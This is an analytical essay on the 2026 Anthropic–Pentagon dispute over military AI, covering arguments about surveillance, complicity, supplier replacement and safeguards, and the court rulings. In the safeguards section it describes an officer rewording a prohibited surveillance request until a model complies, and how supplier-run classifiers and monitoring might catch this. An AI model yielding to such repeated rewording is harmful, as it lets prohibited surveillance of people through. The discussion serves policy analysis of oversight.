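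This directly challenges the "any lawful use" clause, because a contract that permits every lawful use permits more as the technology improves, even if Congress never changes the law. Rozenshtein similarly writes that existing surveillance law predates AI that can monitor millions of people at once. Thompson, of Stratechery, sides against Anthropic on who should decide, but he agrees about the problem. He calls AI a "friction solvent" and says many of the safeguards people thought they had were mostly friction. He also notes that the National Security Agency is part of the DoD, and that the Snowden disclosures showed the agency could be creative in interpreting the law.

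Thompson proposes new laws and stronger oversight. He thinks people who cheer an unelected executive for setting the limits are inviting something worse. He is right that a company's limit is a poor permanent substitute for a statute. But Congress has not yet passed one, and a supplier's limit does not stop it from doing so. Until Congress decides, the limit keeps this supplier's model out of the activity.

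A better objection is that "mass surveillance" is hard to define. Rozenshtein suggests that AI-assisted analysis of public information might be what intelligence agencies need to find real threats. A rule broad enough to cover every worrying use could also block useful work, while a narrower rule might not cover the purchased records that concern Amodei.

OpenAI's conduct suggests that it took this gap seriously too. The company reported that the DoD considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plan to use OpenAI's models for it, but the contract language OpenAI added in March still specifically mentioned commercially acquired personal information. This is the hardest argument for limits to answer, because even a critic of Anthropic's stand accepts its central premise. It supports restricting one kind of use, so a company could accept it completely and still sell the military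 a great deal.

### An arms race and the concentration of power

When one country adopts military AI, its rivals may feel compelled to respond, which could leave every country less secure. Some advocates of closer ties between AI companies and the military acknowledge this danger. Generous and colleagues suggest that the US could preserve its ability to retaliate by preparing many different means of attack, but concede that this could invite "a destabilizing arms race".

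That is a serious problem for governments, but a poor reason for one company to refuse a contract. Other countries would continue their own programmes, and they might not believe that the refusal had affected American capabilities. Generous and colleagues recall that rival powers cooperated on non-proliferation and arms control in the nuclear era, but states made those agreements, not companies. A supplier worried about an arms race would probably achieve more by supporting such an agreement, or by refusing to supply the systems most likely to alarm a rival, than by withholding office software.

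The argument about power within a country is stronger. Rozenshtein warns that AI could greatly expand presidential authority by making mass enforcement possible. Governments have always needed many people to watch, investigate and coerce a population, and some of those people refuse, object or tell a journalist. A government that needs fewer people is less constrained by their objections. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for bright red lines to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

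However, keeping AI away from the state leaves it with the companies. Thompson considers this argument more basic than Luckey's. Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasons that if AI is that powerful, a company that insists on controlling how the military uses it is building a rival centre of power, which no state will tolerate.

Wiblin replies that Thompson slides from predicting what powerful governments do to treating it as acceptable. He also argues that a government with this fear would regulate the whole industry, whereas this one punished a single company over contract terms. That is a good reason to doubt that the fear explains the DoD's conduct, but it doesn't show that the fear is unfounded, and Wiblin says he partly agrees with Thompson's general arguments about government intervention. Concentrated power is a reason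 to want outside rules for both companies and governments, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular sale should go ahead.

### "Someone else will supply it"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover opened a 1975 paper on this excuse with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons (Glover 2003, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Polish translation). The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if he does not do it, someone else will. Rozenshtein applies similar reasoning to military AI, writing that if Anthropic holds firm, the government will get unconstrained AI from another supplier. Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company's representatives in February that the DoD had "many other vendors to choose from".

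Whether refusing to supply the military reduces harm depends on how likely a rival is to step in and how much more harm the rival's model would cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company supplying a model with safeguards causes an expected harm of 4. If it refuses, a rival may supply a model with weaker safeguards, which would cause a harm of 10. If nobody steps in, the harm is 0. If the chance that the rival steps in is q, the expected harm from refusing is 10q, so refusing reduces harm only if q is below 0.4.

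At q = 0.9, the expected harm from refusing is 9, so the company would do less harm by supplying. At q = 0.3, the expected harm falls to 3, and the company should refuse. These conclusions assume that the only aim is to minimise harm and that the harm figures are right. Small changes to those figures can move the break-even point a long way.

| Invented assumption | Refusal lowers expected harm if q is below |
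|---|---|
| Starting case: 4 with safeguards, 10 from the rival | 0.40 |
| The company's safeguards mostly fail, so its supply causes 8 | 0.80 |
| The rival's safeguards are nearly as good, so its supply causes 5 | 0.80 |
| The military needs a model, so having none causes 3 | 0.14 |

In the second row, "better us than them" is a good defence only if the company's safeguards make its product much safer than the alternative. If those safeguards stop working on a military network, most of the defence disappears. In the last row, people who take the adversary argument seriously are so reluctant to refuse to supply the military because they see a military without AI as a source of harm too.

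Nobody knows q, but for the DoD as a whole it was probably high in 2026, since OpenAI stepped in at once and the DoD later moved work to other suppliers. However, q varies with the task. Many companies can offer a model that summarises documents, but far fewer can match the best model at finding software vulnerabilities, so refusal has more effect where a supplier has a clear lead. Replacing a supplier also takes time. OpenAI stated limits of its own, so the rival in this case may have been closer to the third row than to the first.

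A refusal can also influence what other people do. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's paper, explains that an act that seems to make no difference may make one through "spirals", or its influence on others. One AI supplier's refusal might encourage engineers elsewhere to object, or make a limit seem normal in the next negotiation. Acceptance can spread in the same way, and Google's agreement in April may be an example. These effects are hard to measure, and a company can easily exaggerate them to support the choice it prefers.

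### Refusing together

A joint refusal would lower q. If a company has three rivals and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of stepping in, the chance that all three stay out is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. That makes q, the chance that at least one steps in, about 0.66. With the original harm figures, refusing alone leads to an expected harm of 6.6, so it does not reduce harm. If two of the rivals also refuse, only one is left, q falls to 0.3, and refusing does reduce harm.

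Such an agreement would be difficult to keep. The one remaining rival could ask a higher price and might expect years of business, so its chance of stepping in would probably rise above 30 per cent, and the refusal fails again if that chance exceeds 40 per cent. Every member would face the same temptation to sell. Competitors that agreed not to sell to a customer could also attract antitrust scrutiny in the US. The military could turn to downloadable models such as Llama, which no supplier can take back. The government also might not accept the refusal, since Hegseth had warned Anthropic that he could use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without its restrictions.

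The leading AI companies have not publicly agreed on a joint refusal. OpenAI took the milder step of asking the DoD to offer its terms to every AI company. If all suppliers insisted on equally good safeguards, the DoD could change suppliers without getting weaker protections, so the rival's harm would fall from 10 to 4 even if q stayed high. This seems more achievable than a boycott because the companies could keep selling. But it depends on the common terms being good, and OpenAI's request left the DoD free to offer other companies looser ones.

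Without coordination, a company that refuses suffers for it while its competitors get the contract. In *Claude vs. The Pentagon*, Arnet (2026) notes that many philosophers think moral reasons override all others, so people may have to sacrifice a lot to do the right thing. But he argues that when ethical conduct repeatedly leads to failure, society has set up its incentives badly. He doesn't regard Anthropic as a model of sacrifice, since it reached the military partly through Palantir and could survive the loss better than most firms, whereas a small company with one large customer might not survive it. Legal protection against retaliation would reduce what either company loses by refusing, and if more companies then felt able to refuse, q would fall.

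### If complicity is wrong in itself

Some people would reject the whole calculation on the grounds that if it is wrong for a company to take part in something, it is still wrong when someone else would do it instead. Gardner's *Complicity and Causality* (2007) starts from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's line that a courageous person may have to let the lie come into the world, "but not through me".

Kutz turns this attitude into the principle that people are accountable for a wrong in which they intentionally participate, "independently of the actual difference I make". Peter Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes Kutz's example of the firebombing of Dresden in the Second World War. People who took part in the raid have a moral connection to the deaths that someone at home in Iowa does not. We would think something was wrong with a participant who felt no concern because the same number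 would have died without him. On this view, whether a supplier is accountable does not depend on the value of q.

Gardner disagrees with part of this, arguing that nobody can be an accomplice without contributing causally, and that accomplices make their difference through what the principal does. A company can contribute causally even if another would have taken its place, so his view does not support the replacement argument. If the company's model produced the list of targets, the company helped to bring about the strike in the ordinary sense. Being replaceable would make its contribution less essential, which in Lepora and Goodin's terms would tend to reduce its complicity without removing it.

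The deeper disagreement is about whether people should care more about avoiding their own wrongs than about preventing other people's. Agent-relativists, as Gardner calls them, say they should, while agent-neutralists give both the same weight. Gardner imagines kidnappers who will torture a hundred people to death unless their captive tortures one. An agent-neutralist can conclude that the captive should do it. Gardner sympathizes with that side, but adds that people can usually prevent their own wrongs more easily than other people's. An agent-neutralist would want to know q before deciding whether to supply the military, but a strict agent-relativist would not need to.

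A company might try to avoid the problem by saying that it only builds general-purpose models. Kutz considers a similar excuse from Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings who says she only works in the lab, although the lab receives defence funding for technology likely to end up in weapons. Kutz thinks she cannot sincerely make sense of her work without accepting the larger project. Pauer-Studer replies that some people are very good at deceiving themselves and may feel no tension. She would ask whether people's descriptions of their work are coherent, given the rules and aims of their institution. By that standard, a company that adapts its models for military customers and sends engineers to help them would find it hard to defend its claim.

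Kutz's principle applies only to participation in a wrong, so it does not require a company to refuse every military contract. A company that follows it could supply a model for aircraft maintenance or lawful defence and refuse to supply one for mass surveillance, whatever its rivals do. In the illustration with q = 0.9, the company would have to accept that refusing raises the expected harm from 4 to 9.

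## Why do some say that cooperation is the wrong question?

Most arguments about supplying AI to the military depend on details that a yes or no doesn't settle, such as how well the supplier's safeguards work or who chose them. Some lawyers and policy researchers conclude that whether to cooperate is the wrong question. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) accepts that the dispute was partly ethical, but argues that the real issue is how hard it is to govern AI in military settings.

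The critics disagree about what to ask instead. Some would ask which safeguards still apply after the military buys an AI system. Others would ask who may set limits on military AI, and still others would ask whether government purchasing can settle these issues at all.

### Safeguards, authority and procurement

The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) makes the plainest case for asking about safeguards. It argues that company red lines are mostly signalling unless enforceable technical and contractual safeguards back them up. Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, start from human rights standards and reach a similar position. They think a company is responsible for how it trains the model and whether the product can do certain kinds of harm at all, as well as for its decision to sell and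 its written rules.

Others say the issue is who may set the limits. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, observes that the DoD wanted to be responsible for obeying the law itself, without a supplier's restrictions built into the software. It did not say it wanted to spy on Americans unlawfully. He therefore reads the dispute as one about who controls the constraints, and he doesn't think a cabinet secretary and a chief executive should settle that between them.

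Rozenshtein agrees. He imagines that xAI refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement under a new administration in 2029. He says the president should be able to stop doing business with the company. Anyone who thinks Anthropic's values should determine what the military can do with its model would have to explain why xAI's values should not count in the same way.

Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, treats usage policies as companies' attempt to fill a gap left by public institutions. She points out that even the DoD's directive on autonomous weapons is internal policy, not a statute. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) rejects the idea that the lesson is about which company is more moral, because corporate resistance of this kind rarely lasts. The Cato Institute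 quotes the judge in Anthropic's California case as writing that disputes over surveillance, autonomous weapons and the extent of lawful use were "not for this Court to answer in this litigation".

Most of these writers want Congress to decide. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, are more concerned with keeping the state in control. They worry that a supplier can shape military decisions without giving orders, by training a model to refuse, changing it in an update or threatening to withdraw it. In their design, the state owns the software that sends tasks to models, applies restrictions, keeps logs and requires human approval. The state can also replace any commercial model the software uses. Their argument for this design is conceptual, and the paper reports no experimental test of it.

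Tillipman objects to using contracts to make policy. In Washington Technology, she writes that whether companies should be able to impose ethical restrictions on the military is a legitimate question but "the wrong frame" for understanding the dispute, because contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time. She would instead ask whether the government's way of buying AI produces contracts that adequately protect the public interest, and she thinks it does not.

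Her reason is that the government also struggles to get the terms it needs. Agencies often buy AI under rules for commercial products, which limit their ability to demand more than other customers get. That makes it hard to obtain audit rights, data protections or safeguards against dependence on one supplier. Sometimes AI is added to office software that an agency already licenses, and the agency has to renegotiate the whole deal to get different terms for the AI. A fully negotiated contract would let officials ask for more, but it takes longer, and the DoD's leaders have told them to buy quickly.

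A contract also binds only the parties that signed it, and Tillipman objects that rules on surveillance and targeting now come from agreements with individual suppliers. In August, Tillipman repeated that such agreements lack the accountability, deliberation and permanence of statutes (*The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, 2026). They can still affect companies that didn't sign them, because the DoD is the federal government's biggest technology buyer and the conditions it sets can become informal rules for the whole industry (Axios, *AI policy's new power center*).

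These positions can conflict. Suppose a supplier runs a filter on a classified network and can tighten it at any time. Someone who cares most about safeguards might welcome this. Someone who thinks elected bodies should set the limits has reason to object, because a private company is deciding day to day what the military can do. Tillipman would ask what the contract requires when the filter blocks a lawful request. According to the abstract of her Washington Technology article, OpenAI's control over its own infrastructure may constrain the military more than the limits Anthropic wanted in its contract. If so, the DoD accepted a tighter restriction from OpenAI than the one it rejected from Anthropic.

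### The argument about safeguards

The claim about safeguards bears most directly on safety. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm a model does depends on the controls in force when someone uses it.
2. Companies that all agree to supply the military leave different controls in force.
3. So knowing that a company cooperates tells us little about safety.

Two hypothetical suppliers, Harrow and Linden, sell the same model to the same army. Both accept an "any lawful use" clause and say publicly that they oppose mass surveillance. Harrow runs the model in its own data centre, where a classifier scores every request and security-cleared staff can block a user. Linden installs a copy on the army's network, and after that it cannot see or change anything.

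If an intelligence officer asks the model, without authority, for profiles of everyone who attended a protest, its training may lead it to refuse, whether it came from Harrow or Linden. If the officer keeps rewording the request until the model complies, Harrow's staff might notice, but Linden's will not. Harrow can also spot errors across many users and correct them, such as a tendency to confuse two systems of map coordinates. Linden's copy will keep making the same mistake until the army finds it.

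Suppose, for illustration, that users make 1,000 prohibited requests a year and the model refuses 600 of them. With Linden's copy, the other 400 succeed. If Harrow's monitoring stops nine in ten of those, only 40 succeed. Linden would then allow ten times as much misuse as Harrow, even though both companies gave the army the same answer.

However, the gap depends on how good the monitoring is. If Harrow's classifier catches only one in ten, 360 requests succeed, and its customers are hardly safer than Linden's. The gap also closes if the army monitors Linden's copy as effectively as Harrow monitors its own, which is roughly what Wei and Shu recommend. A monitor run by the army could catch an officer who breaks its rules, but it is much less likely to stop surveillance that the army's own leaders have ordered.

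The conclusion applies to companies that agree to work with the military. We can learn more from a refusal, at least about the company's own model, because the military can't pick targets with a model it doesn't have. We learn much less about the safety of military AI as a whole, since the military may buy from another company.

### What evidence would support or refute it

Both premises are claims of fact. To test whether controls affect harm, researchers could give the same model the same prohibited and error-prone tasks with its controls on and off, under conditions close to real use. Records of actual incidents would be better evidence. That premise would be doubtful if the harm stayed about the same, for example because users whom one model blocked switched to another on the same platform. Little evidence of either kind is public. The Federation of American Scientists says the companies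 do not yet have mature ways of testing their systems for high-stakes national security work.

Showing that cooperating companies leave different controls in force requires knowing who can see the prompts, who can change the filters and who can stop a user in each deployment. Public information about this comes mostly from the companies and from outsiders. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety stack. Google accepted a similar clause, but Jacob Krell, a director at a security firm, told ClearanceJobs that Google cannot see how the military uses its model and that the DoD can request changes to the safety filters. If both accounts are right, the two companies differ in much the same way as Harrow and Linden, but OpenAI has an interest in how its deal is seen, and Krell is outside Google's deal.

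Anthropic's lawsuits provide somewhat firmer evidence about what a supplier controls after delivery. The government argued that the company could keep backdoor access to its technology after the military deployed it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that the California court found the company had no such access to models in national security systems. The federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the government, pointed to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two cases involved different statutes, and the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case. The courts' observations about the technology are also compatible, since a delivered copy of a model keeps its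 trained tendency to refuse even though the supplier cannot watch users or intervene unless the parties arrange for it.

Nobody outside the deployments can check most of this. Ryan (2026) says in *When the Guardrails Come Off* that there is no public, independent way to tell whether OpenAI's protections work or exist only on paper. He proposes review bodies with the security clearances and authority to find out. Their reports would be the most direct test of the second premise, even if the public saw only a summary.

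The second premise could also stop being true. If the DoD got every supplier to accept the same clause and remove the same filters on request, we could learn a lot about safety from whether a company cooperates, because any company that supplied the military would have given up those protections. Hegseth's January memorandum pushes in this direction. The argument therefore depends on suppliers being able to negotiate different terms, and it gets weaker as those terms converge.

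### Refusal as bargaining power

One objection is that companies win safeguards by being willing to refuse, since a supplier that will sell on any terms has nothing to bargain with. As Rosen notes, the DoD accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it made the July 2025 award, so a supplier could get limits into an agreement at that time. During the dispute, an article in Just Security urged OpenAI, Google and xAI to align publicly with Anthropic. Claude was then the only model in the military's classified systems, and the DoD would have had no easy replacement if the other companies had insisted on the same restrictions.

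After a sale, a company can also threaten to leave. According to Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?*, Microsoft cut off parts of its contract with the Israeli Ministry of Defence on ethical grounds. But the threat only works if the supplier can switch something off, which Linden could not do. Even if the supplier can, the customer may not let it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

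People who want to focus on safeguards can accept most of this. They see refusal as one way to get safeguards and would judge it by what it achieves. Product quality can also give a company leverage. Altman told OpenAI employees he hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted. Public pressure may help too. Tillipman attributes OpenAI's added surveillance language to the backlash rather than to any legal review, though OpenAI gave a different reason.

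Still, the objection shows that a company's willingness to refuse military work is relevant. If threatening to refuse produces safeguards, that willingness is evidence about the protections the company is likely to get. Whether such threats work is another factual question, and records of the negotiations could help answer it by showing which terms the DoD conceded, to which companies, and whether those companies had threatened to leave. A threat is probably most effective before the military depends on the product.

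### Complicity without a safety failure

Some critics care less about how much harm a model does than about who shares responsibility for it. Batt (2026), in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight*, calls both Anthropic and the DoD complicit in a humanitarian crisis. She accuses American forces of war crimes in Iran, alleging that they approved many targets proposed by Claude without properly considering civilians. She argues that Anthropic's two limits would not have contained the harm to people even if the DoD had kept them. These are allegations, not findings, and Batt works for an advocacy group that made the same argument in a brief to the California court.

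A company can be complicit in a wrong even when all of its controls work as intended. If an army uses a model to plan an unjust attack and the model makes no mistakes, the company has helped with the attack, but its safety record still looks good. The argument about safeguards concerns how much harm is likely, so it cannot show that a company has done nothing wrong.

But safeguards do affect how much responsibility a supplier bears. Allison-Hope and Levine draw on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which apply to companies in every industry, to argue that a company that can reasonably foresee harm should act to avoid, prevent or reduce it. By that standard, Linden bears more responsibility than Harrow if it could have kept some monitoring and chose not to.

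Batt's own example also supports the first premise. She says the missing control was careful human review before each strike. A system that rapidly proposes targets to an officer who spends seconds on each one is dangerous, even though it isn't a fully autonomous weapon and breaks neither of Anthropic's limits. This is a good reason to check every control in force, including the military's own, before deciding that a supplier's red lines have made a deployment safe.

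### Does the argument favour suppliers?

Asking only which safeguards remain after a purchase seems to take the purchase for granted. Some writers do so openly. According to a TechNode Global article, the central question is no longer whether frontier AI companies will work with defence, and Ryan writes that states will certainly use AI to serve their power. A company that wants the contract has good reason to prefer this framing, since it can take credit for each protection it adds without defending the sale.

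Neither premise implies that a sale must go ahead, though. Someone could examine the controls available for a proposed use, find none adequate, and conclude that the company should not supply the model. Ryan may also be right about what states will do, and each company would still be free to decline. He himself worries about whether institutions will be strong enough to constrain the power that AI gives a government, a concern that does little to support a sale.

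The objection is stronger against how people use the argument. Once a company has signed a contract, its staff have work to do and its managers have revenue to protect, so if someone finds the safeguards inadequate, the company is more likely to add another than to cancel the contract. A company that signs without first deciding what would make it refuse has assumed from the start that it will supply the military.

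### Uses that are wrong however well guarded

In his January essay, as quoted by Ryan, Amodei warned that a government could use AI to generate "a complete list of anyone who disagrees with the government". Better safeguards against error would make such a system worse. If a tenth of the people on the list were there by mistake, removing them would help them but make the list more useful for persecuting the rest. Monitoring would not help either if the people watching the system wanted the list.

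For a use like this, the safeguard has to stop the use altogether. The argument still applies, because a prohibition is also a safeguard and needs something to enforce it. Linden may sincerely oppose political lists, but once the army has its copy of the model, only the training can keep the model from producing them. Harrow can at least look for such requests and block them. A company that thinks a use is wrong therefore has more reason to care about which controls still work after the sale.

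The argument gives no way to decide which uses belong in this category. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreign nationals. An engineer could measure how well a filter blocks surveillance of Americans, but whether it should also protect Germans is a moral and political judgement. The dispute over who may set the limits therefore remains even if every control works. If a company judges a use to be wrong and cannot reliably separate it from the rest of the customer's work, its only remaining safeguard is to refuse the sale.

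## What happened when Anthropic kept two limits on military use?

Anthropic offered the DoD almost everything it asked for but refused two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The DoD could have bought from another company, but it went further and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. President Trump also ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under one of the two statutes, so the DoD can still keep Claude out of its systems.

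### From contract talks to an ultimatum

For about two years the DoD treated the limits as ordinary contract terms. Defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the usage policy for DoD work always prohibited both uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the DoD vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. The DoD recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

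The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the DoD discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The DoD told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove all but two of the restrictions. From 4 December, Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language about those two. Amodei offered more than once to help the DoD move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

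Hegseth's strategy memorandum of 9 January made the same demand of every AI supplier, under a heading that included "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, Michael could hardly let Anthropic keep its limits without making an exception to his department's new policy. News reports about the talks appeared over the following weeks, and both men complained in their emails about the "noise".

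A military operation added to the tension. Anthropic gave the appeals court media reports identifying it as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a DoD software vendor. The California court could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else. Michael did not name any step Anthropic took to stop this use, and Amodei told the DoD before the end of February that the company had no objection to it.

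Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and raised no doubts about the model's security. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the DoD would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the DoD might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

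The two threats are hard to reconcile. A department can depend on a product and distrust its maker, but forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the military makes little sense as a way to protect the military. The California court later treated the second threat as evidence that Hegseth did not really regard Anthropic as a danger.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the DoD wanted.

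### The orders of 27 February and early March

Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the DoD six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote that he was directing the DoD to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company.

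These orders reached well beyond military use of Claude. In *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, issued in March, Judge Rita Lin of the California court observed that the National Endowment for the Arts could no longer use Claude to design its website. A business whose customer-service chatbot ran on Claude could not be a defence contractor. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to ban contractors from doing business with Anthropic, and it did not defend the ban, but he never withdrew it.

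Agencies began to comply that day. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The Treasury said the following Monday that it was doing the same.

The DoD prepared its formal case after Hegseth's post. Michael signed a four-page memorandum one business day later, on 2 March, and Hegseth made the designations on 3 March. The memorandum described a risk that had grown during the negotiations. Michael wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought an approval role in operations, become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and questioned Claude's use during active military operations. He warned that the company might disable or alter the model during fighting. On 5 March the DoD's chief information officer told the department to remove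 Anthropic's products within 180 days and to extend the prohibition to contractors' defence work.

Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, the day after the designations, when he sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government argued that it would not have kept talking if its real complaint had been Anthropic's public statements. Lin drew the opposite conclusion. She thought the DoD was pursuing a contract in private while Hegseth and Trump punished the company in public, and that the department would probably have made a quiet deal afterwards.

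### Two statutes and two courts

The two designations rest on different laws. According to Lawfare, Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified DoD networks. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It requires challenges to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

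| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | DoD national security systems | Information technology across the federal government |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
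| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld 2 to 1, 25 September |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation. She did not require the DoD to use Claude, and the department could still change suppliers by lawful means.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It accepted that Anthropic would suffer some harm that money could not later repair. But it described this as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and weighed it against the prospect of judges managing how the DoD obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the order "a resounding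 victory for military readiness", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That overstates the result, because the judges said they had not yet considered the merits, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* points out.

In practice, the April order mattered more to the DoD than Lin's did. The DoD could still exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the department, although civilian agencies could use Claude again and defence contractors could use it in their other business.

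### The California ruling

Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, dealt with Anthropic's speech as well as the statute. In a retaliation case, the company first has to show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government then has to show that it would have done the same thing anyway.

The DoD's argument on that second point was reasonable, since Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment and the government acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin nonetheless found that the DoD had not proved its case. She cited Hegseth's attack on the company's "arrogance" and Michael's references to the press. Nobody at the DoD had raised a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public, although the two limits had been in force throughout. The government also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model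 whatever the contract allowed. If that was the real worry, accepting "all lawful uses" by the deadline would not have removed it.

The court also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting. Anthropic could have corrected a mistake behind the DoD's main fear, which was that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation. The DoD had misunderstood Anthropic's access to deployed models. The government dropped that claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin answered that the DoD tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

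The designation also failed under § 3252. Lin held that the statute covers covert acts and hacking, not "overt, public positions regarding contract terms". A company's openly stated limits are no sign that it will sabotage its customer. She also faulted the procedure. The DoD's rules called for a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael supplied it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained only a standard sentence saying that no such measures were available.

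Although Anthropic won on other points, Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and repeated that the DoD may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit considered only the § 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao had questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

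The majority first noted that Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. Such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The argument over the overseas operation had then left the DoD unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". Katsas concluded that the DoD had "ample support" for finding a security risk.

His conclusion depends on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the statute concerns hostile acts, since the sentence containing the word also refers to sabotage and malicious functions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that a supplier manipulates a product whenever it deliberately changes what the product will do, whatever its motive. RedState quotes Katsas as saying he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that manipulation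 in this sense was a "certainty".

The two disputed limits existed only in a usage policy, but Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A defence system that relied on Claude might therefore "fail to engage". The two courts disagree about how much it matters that Anthropic could train its next model to refuse more. Lin wanted some reason to think Anthropic would do this secretly, and found none. Katsas found it enough that the company shapes the model's behaviour and had shown that it cared about the limits.

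The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the DoD had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. It found no retaliation because, in its view, the DoD had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for advocating AI regulation.

Henderson thought the majority had read the statute too broadly. In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that a contractor facing a demand like Hegseth's must now agree or "risk being designated a national security threat".

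### Can an openly stated limit be a security risk?

Suppose a company trains a model to refuse to order a strike without a person's approval, and tells the DoD so in writing before the sale. On Lin's reading of § 3252, the company is not a supply-chain risk, because it has hidden nothing and shows no sign of wanting to subvert the system. On the majority's reading of § 4713, it could be one, because it has deliberately kept the product from doing something the DoD may want, even though it disclosed the limit.

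The wording supports part of each side's case. Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 act where it had written "an adversary" in the older one, so it probably meant to cover more suppliers. That does not settle what conduct the act covers. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, and Henderson's reading gives those neighbouring words more weight.

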